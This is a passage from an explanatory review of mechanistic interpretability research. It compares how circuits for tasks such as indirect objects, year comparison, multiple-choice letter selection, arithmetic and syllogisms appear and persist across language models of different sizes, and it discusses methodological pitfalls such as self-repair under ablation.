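The individual heads were much less stable than the steps. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through. Other heads took over, and neither the model's performance nor the step scores changed much. Anyone who had identified the circuit by its heads at 10 billion tokens would have wrongly concluded at 100 billion that it was gone. So components don't reliably keep the same role over a long training run, even within one model.

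### What is known about the year comparison

Every Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters learned to compare years (the greater-than task), at roughly the same rate. Tigges and colleagues also extracted circuits for this task but didn't compute step scores for them. They say an appendix briefly analyzes the greater-than circuit, but that appendix covers only the indirect-object task.

For this task, they did measure the presence of certain heads, including induction heads and successor heads. Successor heads respond to an item in a familiar sequence, such as "11" or "Thursday", by raising the score of the next item. Both kinds appeared at about the time the models learned to compare years.

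This is weak evidence about whether the GPT-2 circuit persists. In GPT-2 small, attention heads carry the start year forward and MLPs do the comparison, but Tigges and colleagues did not score MLPs because, they say, the general function of MLPs is poorly understood. A successor head that reads "32" could make "33" more likely, but that would not explain why "50" also becomes more likely. The successor heads also weakened later in training, while performance on years held up. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have come to do the same job, each with a larger effect. Alternatively, the models may never have depended much on successor heads.

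Researchers could test this directly with fairly little compute. They could apply the logit lens to the late MLPs of, say, the 1.4-billion-parameter model to see whether they raise the logits of years after the start year, then patch the paths that lead into those MLPs.

### Larger circuits, smaller shares

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues measured circuit size by counting heads and MLPs, and found that its correlation with model size was 0.9 for the year comparison, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Only the figure for years is reasonably firm, because Pythia has just six models in this range, and a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The averages also include circuits from early in training, which mean little because the models could barely do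 the tasks then.

Makou and colleagues report an apparently opposite trend. In their circuits for copying a repeated sequence of words, the share of edges kept falls from about 31 percent in the smallest model to about 3 percent in the largest. The last column below is that share multiplied by the number of possible edges.

| Pythia model | Heads and MLPs | Possible edges | Share kept | Edges kept |
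|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 54 | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 |
| 160 million | 156 | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 |
| 410 million | 408 | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 |
| 1 billion | 144 | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 |
| 1.4 billion | 408 | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 |

A circuit can have more edges in a larger model and still make up a smaller share of that model's edges. Every component can feed every component in later layers, so the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The 410-million-parameter model has nearly eight times as many heads and MLPs as the smallest model and 61 times as many edges, but its circuit has only about nine times as many edges.

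The 1-billion-parameter model fits neither trend because it has fewer, wider components than the 410-million-parameter model. Circuit size here follows the number of components more closely than the number of parameters.

Even that relation is loose, because circuit size depends heavily on the researcher's settings. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an automated search that patches edges one at a time and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Each step on their scale of thresholds changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. They set the threshold one step higher for the 1.4-billion-parameter model than for the 410-million-parameter model, which has the same layout, and this alone could explain why the larger model's circuit is smaller.

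EAP-IG may also account for some of the growth in circuit size that Tigges and colleagues found. On Makou and colleagues' copying task, EAP-IG circuits as small as those from ACDC recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the models above 160 million parameters, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent. If EAP-IG also ranks edges less well in larger models on other tasks, it has to include more of them to reach 80 percent of the model's performance, and the circuit would grow with model size even if the mechanism didn't.

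Edge counts from different studies are also comparable only if the studies define an edge the same way. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, while another study counts 11,467 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which has the same 12 layers of 12 heads. The counts differ mostly because the first treats the inputs to a head's query, key and value (the content the head copies) as three separate edges.

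### Different connections, one mechanism

Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry the same name to the end of the sentence, and either would be enough. A search that removes unneeded edges one at a time may remove A first, since the model still works with B, and then have to keep B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. The two orders produce different circuits, and both are faithful.

Circuits extracted from different samples of words appear to vary more in larger models. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly using fresh samples of equally common words, and measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap was 80 percent in the smallest model and less than 40 percent in the largest. Switching to rarer or more common words lowered the overlap by only another one to three percentage points.

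The edges that seemed special to one group of words were also more interchangeable in larger models. When Makou and colleagues added one group's special edges to the edges common to all groups, the average gain in accuracy on the other groups was 81 percent of the gain on the group they came from in the smallest model, and 97 percent in the largest. Adding the same number of random edges did very little, so the special edges are useful.

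To check whether such tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, where one cue called for copying from the prompt and another for a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the transformers used different groups of components for the two rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. The procedure could still miss very small effects, or specialisation in individual features or at particular positions in the text.

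The edges common to all groups of words recovered 71 percent of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. In the largest model, the edges shared by most groups still recovered nearly all of it. The larger models had more interchangeable connections, so keeping only the edges found in every extraction would wrongly suggest that the mechanism breaks down as models grow.

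In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small, with the circuit for naming the colour of one object in a list. The two circuits shared about 78 percent of their attention heads, which suggests that heads are general-purpose parts. A head that copies whatever an earlier head points it to can copy names as well as colours, and a part with many uses is more likely to form in other models too.

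Makou and colleagues object that this comparison counts whole heads and extracts only one circuit per task. Counting whole heads can overstate a circuit's accuracy. When they kept all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, instead of only the selected edges, its accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Two tasks could also use the same head but send its output to different places. They cite a 2026 finding by Franco and colleagues that a name-copying head can carry entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates while doing the same job. Finding the same head in two circuits therefore doesn't show that it has the same role in both, or that it performs a shared role in the same way.

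### Picking a letter in Chinchilla

Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the largest Pythia model in which Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from school biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. They examined how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter, but not how it works out which answer is right.

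Smaller models of the same family fail at this task. With five worked examples in the prompt, the full model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, which is about chance. The smaller version did somewhat better, at 32 percent, when Lieberum and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead. Only the full model beat chance on artificial questions that only required matching an option to a given word. The researchers suspect that the smaller models fail more because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text than because the task is hard for a network.

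Three existing methods worked at this size. The first, logit attribution, calculates how much each component directly raises the right letter's logit. It needs only a single forward pass because the final vector is a sum of what all the components have added. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs made up 80 percent of the total positive contribution. Testing only these 45 components made the second method, activation patching, practical for Lieberum and colleagues. The third was plotting where the heads attend.

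Lieberum and colleagues tested the 45 components together by copying their activity from one prompt into another with a different correct letter. Chinchilla then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first prompt, which is good evidence that the answer passes through these components on its way to the output. But the researchers point out that a test like this finds only a cross-section of the circuit. If all the information about the answer has to pass through some set of late components, copying their activity will restore the answer even if the earlier steps are unknown.

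The most informative of the 32 heads are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Attention only reaches backwards, so the A in "(A) church attendance dropped" can't contain information about whether the words after it are right. Lieberum and colleagues found that the correct letter heads choose a label using information from "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of the right answer and move information about it to the end of the prompt.

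This resembles the indirect-object circuit, in which S-inhibition heads direct the name-copying heads to the right name. In both cases, some heads determine where later heads attend, and the later heads copy what is there. The resemblance is suggestive, but it is between two tasks in two very different models, and it could simply reflect how attention heads work.

Other components of Chinchilla specialise in particular letters. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and most of the 13 MLPs make one or two letters much more likely and have little effect on the rest, or make them less likely. So the model's ability to answer with any of the four letters comes partly from these components and partly from heads that follow a general rule.

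### What happened when the labels changed

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads use to match an answer to its label. They found that three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough to distinguish the four labels. In these dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D form separate clusters, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid, and each query points towards the cluster for the right answer. Using only these three dimensions did not change performance on the standard prompts.

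Their guess was that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the same description should work with other labels. They tried several changes:

- With periods or semicolons in place of line breaks, or without the introductory sentence, the description worked as well as before.
- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P in place of A to D, it worked only partly and recovered between a third and a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss.
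- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The queries and keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as the old ones, but less strongly, and least strongly for numbers. The heads therefore seem to combine a general representation of position in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. Saying that they find the right item and copy its label describes their behavior on ordinary exam questions fairly well, but would poorly predict what they do with labels like 1, 2, C and D.

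Tests on the standard prompts alone would have made the account look complete. The step scores in Pythia could have the same limitation, since they come from 70 sentences of one general type. Repeating the measurements with three names, or with job titles instead of names, would show whether the larger models share the algorithm or only match its behaviour on familiar sentences.

### Why ablation can mislead

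In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct contribution to the right letter had a much smaller effect when Lieberum and colleagues patched them and let the change affect the rest of the model. They had no satisfying explanation for this, but suggest that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing activity from two prompts may have unintended effects. The effects of patching also looked confusing when broken down by correct letter, and they suspect backup behaviour is the reason.

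In backup behaviour, or self-repair, later parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have ablated. The backup heads described by Wang and colleagues are one example. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this behaviour the Hydra effect. Makou and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that other heads increase their contribution when researchers ablate an important head.

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. When a researcher ablates it, later heads that had been adding 0.2 now add 1.7, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5 and the head looks a quarter as important as it is. If the researcher then measures the importance of other heads with the main head still ablated, these backup heads will seem central to the task, although they do little in an ordinary run.

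Self-repair is different from redundancy, in which several parts do the same job all the time. Makou and colleagues cite an example from Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. As it writes out its reasoning, several pathways add the same answer token to the output at once, each drawing on a different part of the text. Ablating any one of them might have little effect even if the others didn't change.

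Two methods partly address self-repair. Logit attribution measures a component's direct contribution in an undisturbed run, so self-repair can't affect it, and a large gap between this figure and the effect of ablation is a warning sign. But it leaves out what a component does through other components. Head 18 of layer 24, the main content gatherer in Chinchilla, matters mostly through the correct letter heads that it feeds. The other method is to ablate a head together with its suspected backups, but the number of possible groups grows very fast with the number of heads.

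The problem is worse when comparing models. If a larger model has more backups, ablating the same kind of head will have a smaller effect, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the larger model doesn't use it. A smaller model could also appear to lack a head for this reason, which may explain the missing duplicate-token heads in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if it passed a test for its role and ablating it lowered the logit difference. A duplicate-token head would have failed the second condition if the induction heads could take over its work. They don't report checking for this, though they suggest that self-repair could explain why performance stays stable when heads change roles during training.

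### When a finding should carry over

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify applying a finding about one model to another that nobody has examined. He separates five ways in which parts of two models could correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
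- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they connect to other parts in similar ways.
- **Configuration:** their weights or activity have a similar geometric structure.

Trott considers only a shared function strictly necessary. The other four can strengthen the case, and they don't have to agree with each other.

He tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token. He used four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each in nine versions that differ in their random starting point. For each head, he averaged the attention from every token to the one before it. Strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all four sizes, slightly earlier and more sharply in the larger ones. Their location was less predictable. Even among versions of the smallest model, the strongest head was sometimes in layer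 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

Tigges and colleagues saw similar timing for other heads. In most of their models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-copying heads between 2 and 8 billion. This may be largely due to the shared training data, since models trained on the same text could well learn common patterns at about the same time whatever their size. Similar timing in models from different families would be more impressive. Trott's test also measured only where heads attend, so it doesn't show that the heads affect the models' predictions in the same way.

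Trott argues that even if better automated methods let researchers search every new model for its circuits, they would still need a way to describe what the circuits have in common.

Trott also suggests that the mechanisms most likely to recur are those whose function follows directly from next-token prediction. His main example is induction heads, because text repeats itself and any model that predicts text benefits from detecting the repetition. The indirect-object circuit consists largely of such mechanisms. Comparing years depends more on what the MLPs have learned about numbers, so the persistence of the indirect-object circuit is limited evidence that the year circuit also persists.

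Tigges and colleagues note two limits on how far their result extends: all their models come from one family, and small models can do all four tasks. They think it very possible that tasks beyond the reach of small models allow a wider range of algorithms and would show different trends. Choosing a letter in Chinchilla is such a task. The smaller Chinchilla models can't do it, so they have no working circuit to compare, and a comparison would require another large model that can. Lieberum and colleagues left open whether such a model would use the same algorithm.

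## Arithmetic in open models up to 32 billion parameters

Addition is a harder test of number processing than comparing years, because a sum such as 36 + 47 has only one correct answer, while any of 67 two-digit numbers can complete the end year of a war that began in 1732. If larger models handle numbers as GPT-2 small does, their attention heads should move the two numbers to the end of the prompt, and their MLPs should compute the answer there.

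### How the numbers reach the end of the prompt

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied arithmetic in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used activation patching on pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, patching one MLP, or one layer's attention, at a time. Three places affected the answer most: the first MLP at the tokens of the two numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20, also at the last token.

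A late MLP could matter either because it passes the two numbers along or because it holds the answer. To tell which, Stolfo and colleagues paired questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component between these questions should change little if it carries the answer, but should still have an effect if it carries the numbers. The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect fell from 40.2 to 4.4 percent, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. Results were similar in Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B.

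The late MLPs do more than output numbers. Their share was 8.7 percent when the question only asked for a number already in the prompt, and 4.2 percent for factual questions. In Pythia 2.8B, these MLPs mattered much less for sums with three numbers until Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such sums.

When larger models add, attention moves the numbers and MLPs compute the result, as in GPT-2 small's year comparison. The similarity is loose, because the tasks differ and Stolfo and colleagues patched whole attention layers rather than individual heads. Their results also don't explain how the MLPs turn 36 and 47 into 83, much as Hanna and colleagues could not explain how GPT-2's MLPs get from "32" to "33 and above".

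### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons to find out how language models do arithmetic. They worked mainly on Meta's Llama3-8B, with bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Six attention heads were enough for addition, and the full circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. In the MLPs of the network's second half, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the answers right.

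Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One in layer 24 fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range, including 158, the answer to 226 − 68. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a particular digit in a particular place, or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". The correct answer gets a small increase in its score from more neurons than any other number does, although no single neuron identifies it.

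For 36 + 47, four hypothetical neurons of these types would be enough to pick out 83 from the candidates below. Each neuron adds one point to every candidate that fits its rule.

| Rule | 73 | 82 | 83 | 88 | 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 70 and 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the eighties | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
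| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A neuron that detects answers ending in 3 has to do so before the model has computed the answer, a difficulty the table doesn't show. It has to fire only when the last digits of the two numbers add up to 3 or 13, as with 6 and 7, 1 and 2, or 5 and 8.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one rule. They counted a match when the rule covered at least 60 percent of the prompts the neuron responded to most. Some neurons may fit a rule by accident because there are so many possible ranges and remainders, so the ablations are better evidence. Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Ablating the neurons whose rules fit a particular problem also did much more harm than ablating the same number of neurons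 with other rules. This held in Llama3-70B too.

On average, more neurons matched a problem that Llama3-8B got wrong than one it got right, but their combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model stores a number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the vector for a number $a$ is close to

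$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activity, and each value of $T$ contributes one cosine and one sine. One can picture this as a position on a line together with the hands of four dials. The hand of the first dial goes all the way round every 2 numbers, and the others every 5, 10 and 100.

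To add two numbers, one adds their angles on each dial. For 36 + 47:

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 47 | Total, less full turns | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 169.2° | 298.8° | 83 |
| 10 | 216° | 252° | 108° | Ends in 3 |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | Leaves 3 when divided by 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use several dials because the slowest one is sensitive to noise. That dial gives every number below 100 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise can turn 83 into 82 or 84. On the dial with ten numbers per turn, neighbours are 36° apart. They tried adding with positions on a line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors. The fit was nearly perfect ($R^2 = 0.997$), but this method got fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right.

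To test whether the model uses the dials, they patched the fitted version of a number into a run with a different number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activity. A polynomial with as many terms managed only 3.09. In GPT-J, they traced four stages:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
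3. MLPs 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The third stage, which does the addition, is the least understood. Adding angles requires something like $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does these multiplications. They showed that the dials for 36 and 47 go into the layers in this stage and the dials for 83 come out. This is strong evidence that the model represents numbers as dials, but weaker evidence that it adds them by rotation.

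### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly don't conflict at the level of single neurons. A neuron that fires for sums ending in 3 has a response that repeats every ten numbers, so it could be responding to the ten-number dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark found such repeating responses in the most important 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the dials, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs. The abstract procedure that McCracken and colleagues described for clock-face addition, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the possible answers, fits both accounts.

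The main disagreement is whether the model represents the sum before it starts choosing an answer. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, the late neurons in GPT-J read a sum that earlier layers have computed. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron can respond to its own pattern in the two original numbers, and the model need not represent the sum until the neurons' effects on the output combine. One could test this by replacing the circular representation of the sum 83 with that of 64 after layer 18, then checking whether the neurons labelled "ends in 3" stop firing and those labelled "ends in 4" start.

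GPT-J's mistakes don't settle the question. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent are ten too low and 28 percent are ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for failure to carry, the natural explanation, and found no sign of it. A misread slow dial would produce such errors, but so would a bag of rules in which "ends in 3" works and the range rules are too weak. In the table of rules above, for example, 73 and 93 are among the runners-up.

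The two teams may disagree partly because they focused on different models. Both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Nikankin and colleagues did their detailed work on Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark did theirs on GPT-J. The helix for the sum explains less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that Llama3.1-8B uses a modified algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues also describe a Llama3-8B neuron that responds to differences divisible by 8, which none of the four dials can pick out. The teams also used different problems. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of sums right when the numbers went up to 99 and the prompt told it to output only a number, but 23 percent when the numbers went up to 300 and the prompt had no instruction.

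The two accounts probably describe largely the same circuit in GPT-J, with one covering its neurons and the other covering the representation those neurons take as input. For Llama, the evidence for the rules is stronger than the evidence for the rotation.

### One addition circuit or several

Both teams chose problems in which every number is a single token. Google's Gemma models split numbers into digits, so longer numbers may need different circuits. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) sorted addition problems into 64 kinds by how many digits each number had, from one to eight, and found that different attention heads in Gemma-2-2b mattered for different kinds. They patched only attention heads because they believed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, but Stolfo and colleagues' findings suggest otherwise for arithmetic.

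The follow-up, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, includes the MLPs in its analysis. It ranks all the model's connections by importance for each kind of problem and compares the rankings. The 64 kinds of problem fall into about five families when the cutoff is a rank correlation of 0.6. Sums of equally long numbers form one family, for example, and sums in which the first number is longer form another. Accuracy also differs between families. In some cases it differs by more than 20 points depending on whether the longer number comes first, which would not happen if the model had learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

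The number of addition circuits in Gemma depends on the cutoff, though, and at 0.4 there is only one family. Longer numbers also make longer prompts, so some of the differences may come from heads having to attend further back. Still, the study suggests the useful prediction that a model will do better on a new version of a task if it uses the circuit that already works on the old version.

### The same problem in digits and in words

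In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The largest were Qwen-3 32B and OLMo-3 32B. They gave each model 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers, written in digits ("44 + 22 ="), in English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), in Spanish and in Italian.

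To find the circuits, they paired each problem with a copy that had its plus and minus signs swapped. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP unit at the last token of the prompt contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original over its answer to the swapped version. The usual method looks for the circuit behind the correct answer, which the model often doesn't give, so they used the model's own answers, right or wrong. The top 1 percent of units made up the circuit for that format.

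They measured overlap as Makou and colleagues did, but with units instead of edges. To judge the result, one needs to know what chance would produce. If a model has $N$ units and each circuit is a random 1 percent of them, then 1 percent of one circuit will also be in the other, which is $0.0001N$ units. The two circuits together contain $0.01N + 0.01N - 0.0001N = 0.0199N$ different units, so

$$\text{overlap expected by chance} = \frac{0.0001N}{0.0199N} \approx 0.005$$

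| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Share of each circuit in common | Correlation of overlap with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | About 25% | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | About 14% | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | About 13% | 0.47 (not significant) |
| Chance | | 0.005 | 1% | |

An overlap of 0.145 is therefore about 29 times what chance would give, even though three quarters of the units in each circuit are not in the other. Some of the difference may come from the format of the answer rather than the addition. Each model saw one worked example in the same format as the problem, so it presumably answered verbal problems in words. A neuron that makes the token "66" more likely is of little use when the answer has to begin with "sixty".

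Stolfo and colleagues had found a larger overlap, 50 percent, between the top units for digits and for English number words in one layer of GPT-J. But they used numbers up to 20 and compared the top 10 percent of units, a cutoff at which 9.8 percent would overlap by chance. Relative to chance, de Varda and colleagues found a greater overlap.

Comparing the overlap with chance is also a weak test, because some overlap comes from handling numbers at all. Stolfo and colleagues found that arithmetic and simply retrieving a number from the prompt shared 22 to 23 percent of their top units. De Varda and colleagues don't report a comparison with a non-arithmetic task, or say how much digit circuits from different samples of problems would overlap. Their pairs also keep the numbers the same and change only the signs, so a unit that merely distinguishes "plus" from "minus" could belong to both circuits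 without doing any adding.

### Predicting which problems a model gets right

Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their digit circuit tend to do better on English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. With only 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.92. Larger models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy for some other reason.

The results for single problems are more convincing because they compare problems within one model. For each verbal problem, De Varda and colleagues summed the attribution scores of the digit circuit's units and called the total the problem's loading. Higher loading correlated with correct answers in 12 of 13 models for English (median correlation 0.38), 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The models almost never solved problems with low loading and often, but not always, solved those with high loading, so using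 the digit circuit seems necessary but not sufficient for solving a verbal problem.

They also checked that this did not depend on the approximation by patching the digit circuit's real activity from the original problem into the flipped one and measuring how far the model's preference moved back. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model more often solved problems where the effect was larger. This relation was much weaker for random units.

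In Llama-3.1-8B, loading predicted right answers at least as well as probes, classifiers that de Varda and colleagues trained on the model's internal activity. The model's uncertainty about its next token, a simpler signal, did as well or better. In English, uncertainty accounted for 11.9 percent of the variation and loading for 11.0 percent. In Spanish, the figures were 20.4 and 5.3 percent. Loading still added some predictive information beyond uncertainty in all three languages.

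A circuit found only from digit problems that the model got wrong did not predict success in English, with a correlation of −0.05, compared with 0.38 for the circuit from problems it got right. This suggests that the useful units are those that do arithmetic successfully. But the circuit from wrong answers may also have been noisier, because it came from 400 problems rather than 1,600.

These results show that, within a single model, part of the machinery for "44 + 22" also works on "forty-four plus twenty-two", and that the model is more likely to solve problems that engage this machinery more. De Varda and colleagues point out that shared units need not carry out the same computation. They also compared each model only with itself, so finding the same pattern in 13 models does not establish that the models share one circuit. The study does not link any of them to GPT-2.

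### What remains untested about comparing years

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a mapping trained to convert the importance scores of a smaller model's components into scores for a larger model's components. The resulting circuits were often faithful, especially from Llama-3 1B to 3B, but less so across larger size gaps and in the Qwen-2.5 family. A small model's circuit can therefore help locate a larger one's, at least when the models are closely related.

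For the year comparison, the closest study is *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), which tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on the task. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for each token. All three models gave a valid year 99.6 percent of the time. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the start year.

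Ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. Ablating random heads in the same layers had no effect. In OLMo, the gap between the logits of valid and invalid years still shrank by 2.0, from about 5.0, so the heads contribute something there too. In OLMoE, ablating eight heads that attend to the previous token hurt performance slightly more than ablating the five chosen heads. Xu concludes that the same search finds different circuits in different models.

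The three models could still share GPT-2's algorithm. If OLMo copies the start year with ten heads instead of five, or has backups, ablating five will have little effect. A model can also stay accurate after its copying is impaired, since most start years leave many valid answers. Most importantly, Xu ablated only attention heads, and in GPT-2 small the MLPs compare the years. The experiment tests whether copying the year depends on a few heads, as it does in Pythia.

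No published study appears to have tested the year-comparison mechanism itself in a current model, though better tools for finding it exist. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) scores each connection separately at each token position. In GPT-2 small, this gave year-comparison circuits that were about as faithful as those from the usual method, with far fewer connections. The original prompt may not work in other models because it depends on how GPT-2 splits years into tokens. If a model split 1732 into "173" and "2", for example, the sentence would have to end in "173" so that only the final digit was missing. Researchers could then check whether attention heads copy the "2" and whether late MLPs raise the logits of digits above 2. But with only ten possible start digits, telling a comparison from a memorised list would be even harder than in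 GPT-2.

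## Causal and logical inference in larger models

Researchers studying deduction can replace the words in a problem with letters, so that a model's knowledge of the world doesn't help. They can't do this when studying causal reasoning, because whether rain explains why someone is carrying an umbrella depends on what rain and umbrellas are. This is probably why researchers have learned more about how larger models deduce than about how they reason about causes.

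### Completing a syllogism

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted the model as correct if it gave C a higher probability than B, the middle term, which appears in both premises. B would also be true, since "all A are B" restates the first premise. The task therefore measures whether the model ranks the new conclusion above a repetition, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

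GPT-2 small did very badly, so they looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads and got 67 percent right. They used two kinds of corrupted prompt. To find heads that link the premises, they replaced the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C", which makes B the better answer. To find heads that carry letters to the end of the prompt, they replaced all the letters at once. The resulting account has four stages:

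1. Heads such as 9.9 and 12.1 look for what followed "A are" earlier and copy B to the end, so the model leans towards repeating the first premise.
2. Four induction heads (5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2) detect at the second B that this letter has occurred before.
3. Head 11.10 acts at the C in the second premise. It attends back to the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's score.
4. Later heads bring the result to the end of the prompt. Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy C, and head 19.1 seems to lower B's score further.

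Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing attention heads' outputs with their averages. Ablating the circuit's heads steadily lowered the logit difference between C and B, while ablating all the other heads left the model's preference for C fully intact. The results were the same with numbers in place of letters, and with "Each ... is" in place of "All ... are". But the MLPs stayed on throughout, so these tests don't show what the MLPs contribute.

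Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction, rather than applying a rule as a trained logician would. It resembles the indirect-object circuit, which also finds the item that occurs twice and lowers its score. But the middle term occurs twice in invalid syllogisms too. In "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", lowering B's score leaves C, but "all A are C" doesn't follow from the premises. They tested only valid forms, so they have no evidence that the circuit can tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones.

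Fifteen forms of syllogism are valid whatever their terms refer to. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient in all four forms where GPT-2 medium scored at least 60 percent, and in a fifth where it scored 43 percent. Word order seems to affect accuracy considerably. In eight forms the first premise has the shape "A are B", which makes the model more likely to repeat it. Accuracy averages 29 percent on these forms and 53 percent on the other seven. It was lowest on "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are", where the model preferred C only 4 percent of the time.

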